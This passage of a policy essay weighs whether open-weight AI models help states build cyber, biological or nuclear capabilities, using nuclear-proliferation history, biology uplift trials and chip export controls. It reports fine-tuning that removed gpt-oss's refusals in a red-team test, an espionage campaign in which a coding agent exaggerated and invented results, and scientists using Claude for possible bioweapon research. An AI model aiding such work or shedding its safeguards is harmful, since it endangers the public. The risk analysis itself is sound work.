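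Depending on someone else's model also has technical drawbacks. Every language model has a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and AI Singapore kept Nvidia's because replacing it would have meant changing parts of the finished model. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, Nvidia's tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer, so the same sentence takes more computing. *SEA-LION-v4.8* suggests that extra training data can't fully make up for this inefficiency.

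Singapore also got technical support from Alibaba for the November 2025 version, which makes that part of the programme look more like nuclear assistance, where the supplier sends experts. If Singapore learned partly by working with Alibaba's engineers, a state that Alibaba would not help could expect to learn less.

### Other countries did move on to their own training

South Korea's government wants companies to train their own models. In August 2025 it began a competition in which five groups of companies were to build independent models, with about 200 billion won ($136 million) in support, according to The Korea Times (2025). It eliminated two groups in January 2026. Digital Today reports that the model from one of them, Naver Cloud, did not meet the criteria for independence.

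Two of the three remaining companies had earlier built models on foreign weights. Upstage became known in 2023 for SOLAR, an enlarged version of a model from the French company Mistral. SK Telecom released a model based on Qwen in mid-2025. That December it released a new model for the competition, with 519 billion parameters, and called it the country's first on that scale (SK Telecom, 2025). The third, LG, had been training its own models for years.

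In India, the start-up Sarvam AI has alternated between adapting other companies' models and training its own. It adapted Llama 2 to Hindi in 2023, trained a small model from scratch in 2024, and used a Mistral model as the base for a larger one in 2025. The Indian government then gave it access to subsidised chips for a national model, and in February 2026 it presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch.

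The Gulf states were able to start without foreign weights. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained its first Falcon models from scratch and released them in 2023. The university behind K2-Horizon trained a 65-billion-parameter model in 2024, then fine-tuned a Qwen model in 2025 to make K2 Think. Saudi Arabia used both approaches at the same time for its ALLaM models, training some from Llama 2 and another from scratch.

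Upstage and Sarvam are the best evidence that adapting models can lead to original training. Both started with foreign weights and later trained much larger models of their own. But companies and governments that badly want their own model will probably practise on free ones and also pay for original training, so the practice need not have led to the training. The nuclear studies have the same problem. LG and the Technology Innovation Institute trained original models without first adapting foreign ones. In South Korea and India, the larger models also followed government decisions to provide chips.

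I think open weights shorten training a little for teams that already have backing, but rarely lead to new teams with backing. If so, they still help a programme by training its people, but less than in the nuclear case. That training also applies mainly to building frontier AI rather than to other dangerous capabilities, since an engineer who teaches a model Tamil doesn't learn how to enrich uranium.

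### Do free models starve local training?

Open models could also reduce the number of people who can train a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ministry can spend $1 million adapting an open model and get a system that scores 80 on the tests it cares about, or spend $50 million training its own and get one that scores 65. An official who only wants a useful system will adapt the open model. As open models improve, training one from scratch becomes harder to justify, and engineers who would have learned to train models learn to adapt them instead.

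Singapore fits this account well. Thian's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* describes a programme that aims to find its own place among existing models without repeating work already done. *OpenSeal* (2026) lists the best-known models for Southeast Asia, which come from several developers and all build on open weights from elsewhere.

South Korea fits it less well, because the government made independence a condition of its support. But Money Today (2026) reports that in August 2026 the science ministry was considering a major restructuring of the competition because Korean models were so far behind the world's best. SemiAnalysis is more positive. It puts the total government budget at about $350 million, tiny by American labs' standards, and thinks the results show that a decent model may cost less to train than most people assume.

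Free models therefore probably crowd out local training when a government wants cheap public services, but a government that wants independence may keep paying for its own models even when they are worse. Governments that worry most about foreign pressure are more likely to want independence and to be interested in military uses, so free models may displace the least local training in the countries where displacing it would matter most for security.

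Dependence on foreign weights is also a weaker restraint than dependence on foreign reactor fuel, because a supplier can stop delivering fuel but can't take back a downloaded model. But Woodward and Rogoyski warn that countries relying on Chinese releases would be exposed if Beijing restricted future ones, because their copies would fall behind as other countries got better models. That could hold back a country that wants to stay near the frontier, but it does little to stop one that only needs today's model for a particular job.

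### Money and organisation

Free weights remove one obstacle among several. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Adoption takes less money if the technology also has commercial uses. Horowitz expected organisations to change more easily if they spend on experiments, define their main task broadly and are too young to have built up layers of rules and internal vetoes.

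Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisational change, and few navies have ever used them well. Money was the main obstacle to acquiring nuclear weapons. Suicide bombing is cheap but requires a group to change how it recruits, trains and thinks about its members. Newer militant groups took it up, while older ones with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not.

An open model moves AI some way from the first kind of innovation towards the third. The purchase price falls to zero, although a state that wants thousands of agents still needs tens of millions of dollars a year. The organisational demands stay the same. Two countries might download the same model and own the same 1,000 chips. In one, the cyber command lets a small team connect the model to its tools, try it on real work and change its procedures when something fails. In the other, each agency keeps its data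 to itself, and six departments must approve every new use. The theory predicts that the first country will get much more out of the model.

Apart from chips and datasets, Ward-Jackson and McBride's plan for Europe mostly calls for organisational measures that don't come with a downloaded model, such as permanent labs, officials who are used to switching between models, and agreement in advance on what counts as a crisis.

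Horowitz's theory helps explain why some states succeed in using an innovation and others fail, but it is less useful for explaining whether a government wants a capability in the first place. It is also based mainly on technologies that couldn't help with their own adoption.

A capable model can do some of that work, such as writing the software that connects it to other systems, explaining an error message to a junior engineer, or carrying out tasks that a state would otherwise have to train people for. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group handed an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work to a coding agent from Anthropic. People still had to check the results, because the agent exaggerated some and invented others.

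The most important difference between a model and a reactor is that a model can do some of the work of trained staff, while a reactor only adds to the need for them. A state short of skilled people could make up part of the shortage with AI agents, especially in cyber operations, where nearly all the work happens on a computer. But it would need chips to run them, and a state with few trained people often has few chips as well.

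## Can a model replace the hands-on knowledge that weapons work requires?

A state that has chips and a free model may still lack people who know how to make a weapon work. Much of their knowledge is tacit, meaning that it is hard to put in writing. If a model can supply this knowledge, open weights weaken a long-standing obstacle to weapons programmes. Otherwise, a downloaded model mainly gives the state better access to written information.

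### How a country can forget part of a bomb

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the classic case that weapons work requires hands-on knowledge in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories, who had learned the job over many years from older colleagues. The designers relied on computer simulations, but these simplified the physics, so they had to judge how far to trust each result. They developed that judgement by comparing predictions with test explosions.

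MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world would partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. A later generation could build them again but would have to rediscover much of what the documents leave out.

They also pointed to the first countries that tried to copy the American bomb. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies, and Britain had sent scientists to work on the Manhattan Project, yet both took longer to build a bomb than the United States had taken to invent it. However, both countries also had to obtain uranium and build reactors, which weakens the delay as evidence that they lacked hands-on knowledge.

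The United States later lost some of this knowledge. When it began refurbishing an ageing warhead in the 2000s, it could no longer make a material code-named Fogbank, which it had produced in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that nearly all the staff who knew it had left. Recovering the process took years and tens of millions of dollars.

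A language model learns mostly from text, so it can't repeat what nobody wrote down. But it might work out a missing step from general chemistry and physics, as the American engineers eventually did.

### Biological weapons and the limits of written instructions

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar argument about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). The Soviet programme had ample money and tens of thousands of staff, but it struggled even to transfer production of a weapon from one site to another. A new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had written instructions for an anthrax weapon the Soviet military had already developed, but it still needed several years and help from specialists at older sites to produce the weapon. Secrecy made this harder by keeping teams from learning from each other.

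Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had money, laboratories and some members with scientific training. It tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s, but nobody is known to have died from those attacks. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon, killed more than a dozen people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames the biological failures partly on the cult's secretive and chaotic management.

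Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) think the barrier is lower. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an essay from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, they object that people use “tacit knowledge” to mean very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in weeks without a teacher, and can learn to run a whole protocol in weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

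Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also doubt that the need for tacit knowledge offers much protection. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. But a single success doesn't show how often such attempts fail, and this one involved explosives rather than living organisms.

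The amount of hands-on knowledge required depends on what someone is trying to make. A military usually wants weapons that survive storage, work reliably and can be produced in quantity, and making them takes more expert judgement than a crude attack does. But a state can hire experts or spend years training them.

### What models can do on paper

Models already do very well on written troubleshooting questions. According to the evaluation group METR (2026), OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on such questions in the virologists' own specialties.

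Models also help novices with computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several models beat novices with only the internet on seven of eight sets of tasks. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. However, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't making full use of them. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, points out that the fourfold gain in accuracy was a rise from 5% to 17%, so most answers were still wrong.

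Most of these tests use questions that someone else has framed, but a working scientist has to decide what to try next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested this skill using 20 decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. They gave AI agents everything the laboratory knew at the time and compared each agent's choice with the laboratory's. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria.

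This suggests that expert judgement is still a weak point even for the strongest closed models of late 2026. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the relevant knowledge but hadn't used it. An experienced scientist could give such hints, so the same model may be more useful to an expert than to a beginner. The benchmark is small, though, and a laboratory's own decision was not necessarily the best.

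### A trial with 153 beginners

The largest public test of people doing real laboratory work with AI took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

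Participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks used a harmless virus to model how a scientist recreates a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals and a list of supplies, some of which were irrelevant, but no instructions. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

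The p-values in the table count only chance gaps in the models' favour.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.76 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.06 |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.03 |

The models made no detectable difference on the main measure, but so few people finished that the result is very imprecise. The 95% range runs from a three-quarters reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

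The researchers then combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned in advance. It estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.6. The group with AI also got further through the work, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. So AI probably helped a little, and a very large benefit for beginners like these looks unlikely.

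People who had tried to predict the result overestimated both how easy the work was and how much AI would help. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 generalist forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with models.

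Participants with access to the models used them heavily, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. But both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show what to do with your hands and what healthy cells look like. Participants with models also came to consider them less useful over the weeks.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

At first, manual skill seemed to be the obstacle in the trial. Of the 60 people with models who ordered materials for the DNA task, 56 had apparently ordered the right ones, but only 12 completed the task.

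Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found a different explanation for many of the failures. Many participants had ordered the right pieces of DNA along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempts. Of those, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

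A computer can work out which pieces to choose, but the 2025 models often gave wrong advice about it. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Of the 29 who chose correctly, 17 still failed, so good advice about the pieces would not have removed the hands-on problem.

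Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly written prompts better. The trial therefore probably understates how much current models would help a beginner. But participants didn't have to find a building, buy equipment or obtain materials without attracting attention, and a model may not solve those problems. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effects in the real world.

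### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open model

The trial used closed models. A test of an open model also has to consider how a hostile user could modify it, which OpenAI tried to do before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an adversary with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build a similar one from scratch. To simulate this adversary, they used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

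Extra training brought the model's refusal rate close to zero without damaging its general abilities. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it refused fewer questions and partly because it had become better at biology and at searching the web. It scored about the same as o3 on a set of outside tests and somewhat lower on most of OpenAI's own tests. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

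Hacking performance barely improved. The original model already complied with hacking tasks, and its failures came mostly from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or managing its time poorly. In simulated networks, where it had to chain many steps, it solved nothing without hints.

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the altered model had not reached the "High" risk level in either field, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also found that at least one other open model already scored about as well on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues had not given those other models the same extra training, so the comparison may understate their potential.

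For biology, OpenAI defines its "High" threshold as giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. A state with a staff of microbiologists is not a novice, so a model below this threshold could still help it, and a model above the threshold could add little to what its staff already know. Wallace and colleagues also warn that open models could reach a dangerous level through a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last.

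Published biology results for later open models are patchy. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that Meta's CWM scored at or below gpt-oss and two other open models of similar ability. But CWM was not near the frontier, and comparable public results for the strongest open models of late 2026, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, are hard to find. OpenAI treated its closed model ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology in July 2025. If open models trail closed ones in biology by the usual few months, they probably reached a similar level by early 2026, though this is an inference from general scores.

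### What about people who are already experts?

Zhang proposes describing an adversary by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The participants in the 2025 trial had a good laboratory but little knowledge, no organisation and eight weeks. We can infer little about state programmes from the trial's result, because they may have strong organisation and specialists with decades of experience, and they can keep trying for years.

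Experts might gain either more or less from a model than beginners do. An expert already knows much of what a model could teach, but can ask precise questions and spot wrong answers, which the beginners in the trial often failed to do.

The few controlled studies of experts suggest that models help them, at least with planning. In a 2024 OpenAI study of GPT-4, the accuracy of answers rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among 50 biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 among 50 students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic reported a clearer effect in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists at doctoral level scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 on written protocols for dangerous scenarios with a model, and 0.37 with the internet alone. The assessors judged that even the best plans were not fully workable.

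These studies scored plans, not laboratory work. No public randomised trial seems to have measured whether experts succeed more often in the laboratory when they have a model. GovAI says researchers should start piloting designs for such trials, which will be considerably harder to run. A beginner can attempt a standard task in eight weeks, but a useful test of an expert might involve a year-long research problem that only a handful of people could attempt. A state's weapons scientists would also not volunteer for a trial.

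AI could help experts in ways that a test of beginners would miss. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* suggests that experts could use agents to try out many more designs. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that agents could begin to operate specialised biological software, which might mean a programme needs fewer specialists. The researchers did not test whether the agents could design anything dangerous.

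Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which trained scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. These cases show that some scientists want a model's help with such research, but not how much the model helped.

They also show why open weights might appeal especially to a secret programme. Anthropic found these users because their requests passed through its servers. A weapons laboratory can't safely discuss its problems with a foreign company or with colleagues at a conference, but it can run a downloaded model on an offline computer. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that secrecy cut Soviet scientists off from people who could have helped them. A private model could replace some of that contact, though it wouldn't contain what another secret team had learned unless someone shared that team's records.

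### How much of the work happens on a computer?

A simple formula shows why the same model may transform one kind of programme and barely affect another. If a share *s* of a programme's time goes on work that a model can do or speed up, and the model makes that work *k* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*]

The shares below are invented, but their order is realistic.

| Type of work | Share a model can speed up | Overall speed-up if that share goes five times faster | Limit if that share takes no time at all |
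| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber operations | 90% | 3.6 times | 10 times |
| Biological weapons | 40% | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Nuclear weapons | 20% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

As models improve, slow physical steps account for a growing share of the remaining time. Cells take days to grow, and an enrichment plant takes years to build. The formula covers only programmes that would eventually have finished without a model, so it leaves out cases where a model turns a failure into a success.

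Cyber operations have the lowest barrier because a model can do most of the work itself rather than teach someone how to do it. Open models have also improved quickly. In 2025, gpt-oss solved none of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. Within a year, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 made substantial progress on a 32-step simulated attack. The tests differ, but both required long chains of actions. Even so, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models.

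Some hacking skill remains hard to replace. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. A state could make that many attempts when looking for flaws in a copy of some software on its own computers. But hundreds of failed attempts against a live network would probably alert the defenders, so an operator still has to judge when to act.

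In biology, a model can help with design, planning and diagnosing failures, but someone still has to do the physical work. That could change if programmes connect models to automated laboratories, which would let the models run experiments and learn from the results. A state could afford such equipment more easily than an individual could.

### Nuclear work still needs fissile material

A model cannot produce enriched uranium or plutonium. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, accept this limit but argue that AI could help with much of the other work, such as designing a weapon, planning an enrichment plant and guiding less experienced staff through difficult steps. No one has to build an AI specifically for weapons work, since companies already want models that excel at mathematics, coding and science in general. Allison and Herzog think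 "open-source AI" might make covert enrichment possible within a few years.

Their main concern is whether a state could hide a programme. They model a race between technologies that help states build weapons in secret and technologies that help others detect them:

relative advantage = ability to evade detection − ability to detect

Evasion starts at 20 and detection at 50 on an invented scale. Evasion improves smoothly as AI and other technologies advance, up to a ceiling of 120, which represents physical limits such as the supply of material. Detection improves in occasional jumps. In the basic version, an average of 0.05 secret attempts occur worldwide each year. In another version, that rate can rise up to fourfold when evasion gets far enough ahead of detection, because more governments are then tempted to try.

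| Scenario | Evasion technology initially doubles every | Undetected attempts expected in ten years | Same, if a lead in evasion tempts more states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited AI | 36 months | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 0.40 | 1.44 |

A large early investment in detection nearly eliminates the risk in the slowest scenario but only cuts it from 1.44 to 0.90 in the fastest. Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI advances that quickly, governments may also need to restrict model weights or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

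The model helps separate two effects of AI, since the third column holds the number of attempts fixed and the last column lets it grow. More than two-thirds of the risk in the fastest scenario comes from extra attempts, or initiation. But Allison and Herzog assumed the increase in attempts rather than observing it. The 0.40 also follows almost directly from the inputs. Evasion overtakes detection after about a year, and nine years at 0.05 attempts a year, with a 90% chance of escaping detection, gives roughly 0.4. They describe the model as a way to structure thinking, not a forecast.

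The model also gives too little weight to fissile material. Its ceiling for physical limits is about twice the level that detection reaches without extra investment, so it hardly restrains a state in the fastest scenario. The model doesn't distinguish a country that already has an enrichment plant from one with no nuclear industry, and it counts every undetected attempt as a success.

Allison and Herzog count about ten advanced states that already have complete knowledge of the nuclear fuel cycle and have not built weapons. These states don't lack expertise, so a model would change little for them. A country with no plant, few engineers and no source of uranium would also gain little. The states that could gain most are those that have begun to build centrifuges and keep failing, like most of the eighteen that have tried. Good engineering advice might save them years or rescue a programme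 that would otherwise have collapsed. No published trial has tested whether a model can give such advice.

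## What restraints came with nuclear trade, and do any come with open weights?

Reactor suppliers asked buyers for promises, expected inspections and could stop delivering fuel. Miller argues that such restraints roughly cancelled out the technical help. Hardly any of them come with open weights. A country struggling with its centrifuges could ask a downloaded model for advice without any supplier knowing.

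### Promises and licences

Nuclear suppliers usually made recipients promise to use the equipment only for peaceful purposes. India had made Canada such a promise about the CIRUS reactor, which is one reason it called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The promise didn't prevent the test, but India lost Canada's nuclear cooperation for breaking it.

The nearest equivalent to nuclear trade restraints for an open model is the licence, the legal terms that a user accepts by downloading the weights. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence prohibited military use, and that its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes anyway. Meta could do little about this, because no court could make a foreign army delete a file, and Meta couldn't keep the next version from one country while publishing it for everyone else. Some developers, such as DeepSeek, have released models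 under the MIT licence, which allows any use.

Licences matter more to companies with customers and assets in places where the developer could sue. Some companies like this that sell military software to a state might avoid a model with a restrictive licence, but the state's own laboratories can ignore the terms.

### Inspections and records

Nuclear inspection is largely bookkeeping. The operator declares how much material a plant holds, and to check this, inspectors count fuel rods, seal containers and install cameras. This works because moving uranium from a plant into a bomb leaves less at the plant. Copying model weights leaves the original file unchanged, so an inspector couldn't detect the copying by checking the original.

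A hosted model leaves a record of what users ask. In 2024 OpenAI told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, that it and Microsoft had disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using its models. It said it could not have done so if the weights had been public. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of NTIA's report on open models, likewise says that American developers cannot tell when or how a foreign military uses weights on its own machines. But it notes that these hackers used closed models even though open ones were available. Some states will evidently risk detection to get a better or more convenient tool, though that becomes less likely as open models improve.

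According to Özcan and colleagues, the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor an open model after release, and asks them to focus on safeguards, documentation and warnings beforehand.

### Supplies that someone can cut off

A power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, which gave the United States its leverage over Taiwan in 1977. A hosted AI model gives the supplier's government similar leverage, which works within days. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones. A second letter exempted some trusted partners two weeks later, and international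 access to Fable returned on 1 July.

The same letter would have achieved very little against a published model, because its users would already have had their own copies.

Cutting off customers also gives them a reason to find alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski compare hosted AI to the American GPS system. Washington could deny the signal in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though most of Europe was allied with the United States. After the June directive, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Open weights are an obvious way to avoid that danger, so the more often Washington cuts off access to closed models, the fewer users may depend on them.

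### Facilities that outsiders can watch

Miller showed that a nuclear energy programme attracts the attention of foreign intelligence agencies. A downloaded model attracts far less attention. The two servers that can run Kimi K3 draw roughly 20 kilowatts, about as much as three electric cars charging at home.

Satellite images can help find a data centre with thousands of chips because they show its power lines and cooling equipment. But they don't show whether the chips are processing hospital records or looking for flaws in foreign software. An enrichment plant has far fewer innocent uses than a data centre.

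### What follows if Miller is right?

Miller's argument amounts to a subtraction:

net effect = technical help − political restraint

Open weights that come with no restraints could raise the odds of a dangerous programme more than a reactor does, even if they help much less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor programme gives 10 units of help towards a bomb and brings 10 units of restraint, for a net effect of zero. A downloaded model that gives 3 units of help and brings no restraint has a net effect of 3.

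This inference could fail. Miller's results are also consistent with reactors giving little help to begin with. If so, the restraints had little to cancel, and we can infer little from their absence elsewhere. A model may also give almost no help to many programmes, particularly nuclear ones that lack fissile material.

Many restraints also apply to the state rather than to what it bought. South Korea feared losing American military protection, and would have feared this even if its engineers had learned everything from a free model. Inspectors still visit the uranium plants of a country that uses AI. For nuclear programmes, open weights remove few of the old restraints, though they may make them easier to get around. Cyber operations, by contrast, never had inspectors or fuel suppliers, and a state that runs its own model also avoids the monitoring that comes with a hosted one.

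Whether open weights remove restraints depends on what a state would use without them. A state that would otherwise use a closed American model escapes the restraints on that model by switching to open weights, while a state that would otherwise train its own model would not be under those restraints in either case.

### Can chips do the job of reactor fuel?

Chips are the one major input to AI that a supplier can still withhold after the weights are public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after release, but only at the right chokepoints.

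The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company with its headquarters or parent in China needs a licence even for chips going to an office outside China. The same rule applies to other countries under an American arms embargo.

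US policy on chip exports has loosened as well as tightened. In January 2026 the United States began to review licence applications to sell chips like the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The conditions in the BIS rule look more like nuclear safeguards than anything that comes with a model. An independent laboratory must check every shipment, and the buyer must screen remote users. The applicant must also list any remote users from China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and a few other countries, though the list doesn't show what they do with the chips.

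Chinese companies could get around the export rules by renting chips in countries such as Malaysia instead of importing them. BIS (2026) says its November 2026 rule is meant to stop this. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks chips sold there might end up elsewhere, but it exempts many American buyers.

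"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the limit equals roughly 760 H200s.

That is enough to run 47 copies of Kimi K3. It could also train a model like the largest K2-Horizon in about three and a half months, on the same assumptions as before. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a common legal threshold for the most advanced models, would take about twelve years. So the rule makes it hard to train a frontier model on rented chips but does little to prevent the use of a model that someone else has published.

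The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. A customer might therefore stay below it by renting from several unconnected sites. This would be awkward for training a model, which needs chips that exchange data constantly, but easy for running AI agents, since each copy of the model can work alone.

### Smuggling and Chinese chips

Chips are also easy to hide. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. If the chips were as powerful as H200s, even 10,000 of them would provide thirteen times the new limit on rented computing power.

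China also makes its own AI chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend series. Huawei produces far fewer chips than Nvidia, and they need more electricity for the same work. A buyer with cheap electricity can compensate by using more chips. If production grows, China could sell to governments that the United States refuses to supply, much as Pakistan sold enrichment technology to states that could not buy it from the main exporters.

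These leaks weaken the controls without making them useless. A state that gets 5,000 chips when it wanted 50,000 can run only a tenth as many agents. The controls may also slow future open releases, since Chinese developers need chips to train the models they publish.

### How chips differ from fissile material

Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a few extremely expensive plants that take a new competitor many years to build. But the comparison is weaker in other respects.

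Physics sets a fixed minimum amount of nuclear material for a bomb, and a state with less than that can't build one. By contrast, a state with half the chips it wants can still run half as many agents, so a chip shortage usually slows a programme instead of stopping it. The number of chips needed for a given task also tends to fall as developers make models more efficient.

Weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, so a large stockpile is suspicious in itself, whereas companies buy AI chips by the million for ordinary business. A state can also use chips in other countries over the internet, but it must have the uranium itself to build a bomb.

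Chip controls work best against programmes that need a lot of computing, such as training a frontier model or running a large cyber campaign. They do little to prevent a weapons laboratory from using one copy of a model.

### How American rules came to exempt open weights

The United States has restricted chips and, briefly, access to a running model, but not published weights. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* quotes the 2024 NTIA report's conclusion that the government should not restrict open weights but could not yet tell whether they brought more additional risk than benefit. In its chapter on geopolitics, NTIA worried that rival states would save money on training and could get around the chip controls. It described the additional military risk as unknown.

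In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, the first to put model weights under export control. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights because the Bureau of Industry and Security judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the risks for now. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal a model when a better one could be downloaded. Each stronger open release would therefore have left fewer closed models under control.

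The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 chip rule formally removed most of it, including the category for model weights.

By then the administration had started a different kind of oversight. An order signed in June set up government checks of the most advanced models for national security risks, O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*. By its own terms, the order creates no mandatory licensing for new models, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. The framework that followed in August gives officials 30 days to review a model before release, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it applies only to closed models and states that it does not restrict open models after release.

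Oddly, the government reviews models that developers can monitor and switch off but exempts open models, which they can't. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a lobbyist explained the exemption by saying that a voluntary system was never going to reach Chinese developers. That doesn't explain why American open models are exempt too. Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026) that officials were considering adding open models, but according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

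Officials have considered tougher action against Chinese models. According to Axios, the options include making American companies that host the models liable for security breaches, and putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would bar American companies from doing business with them without a licence. The Treasury secretary said sanctions were "on the table", while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad limits on open models, according to Lawfare. Zhou (2026) observed in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had put none of the Chinese open-weight developers on the list because of their models.

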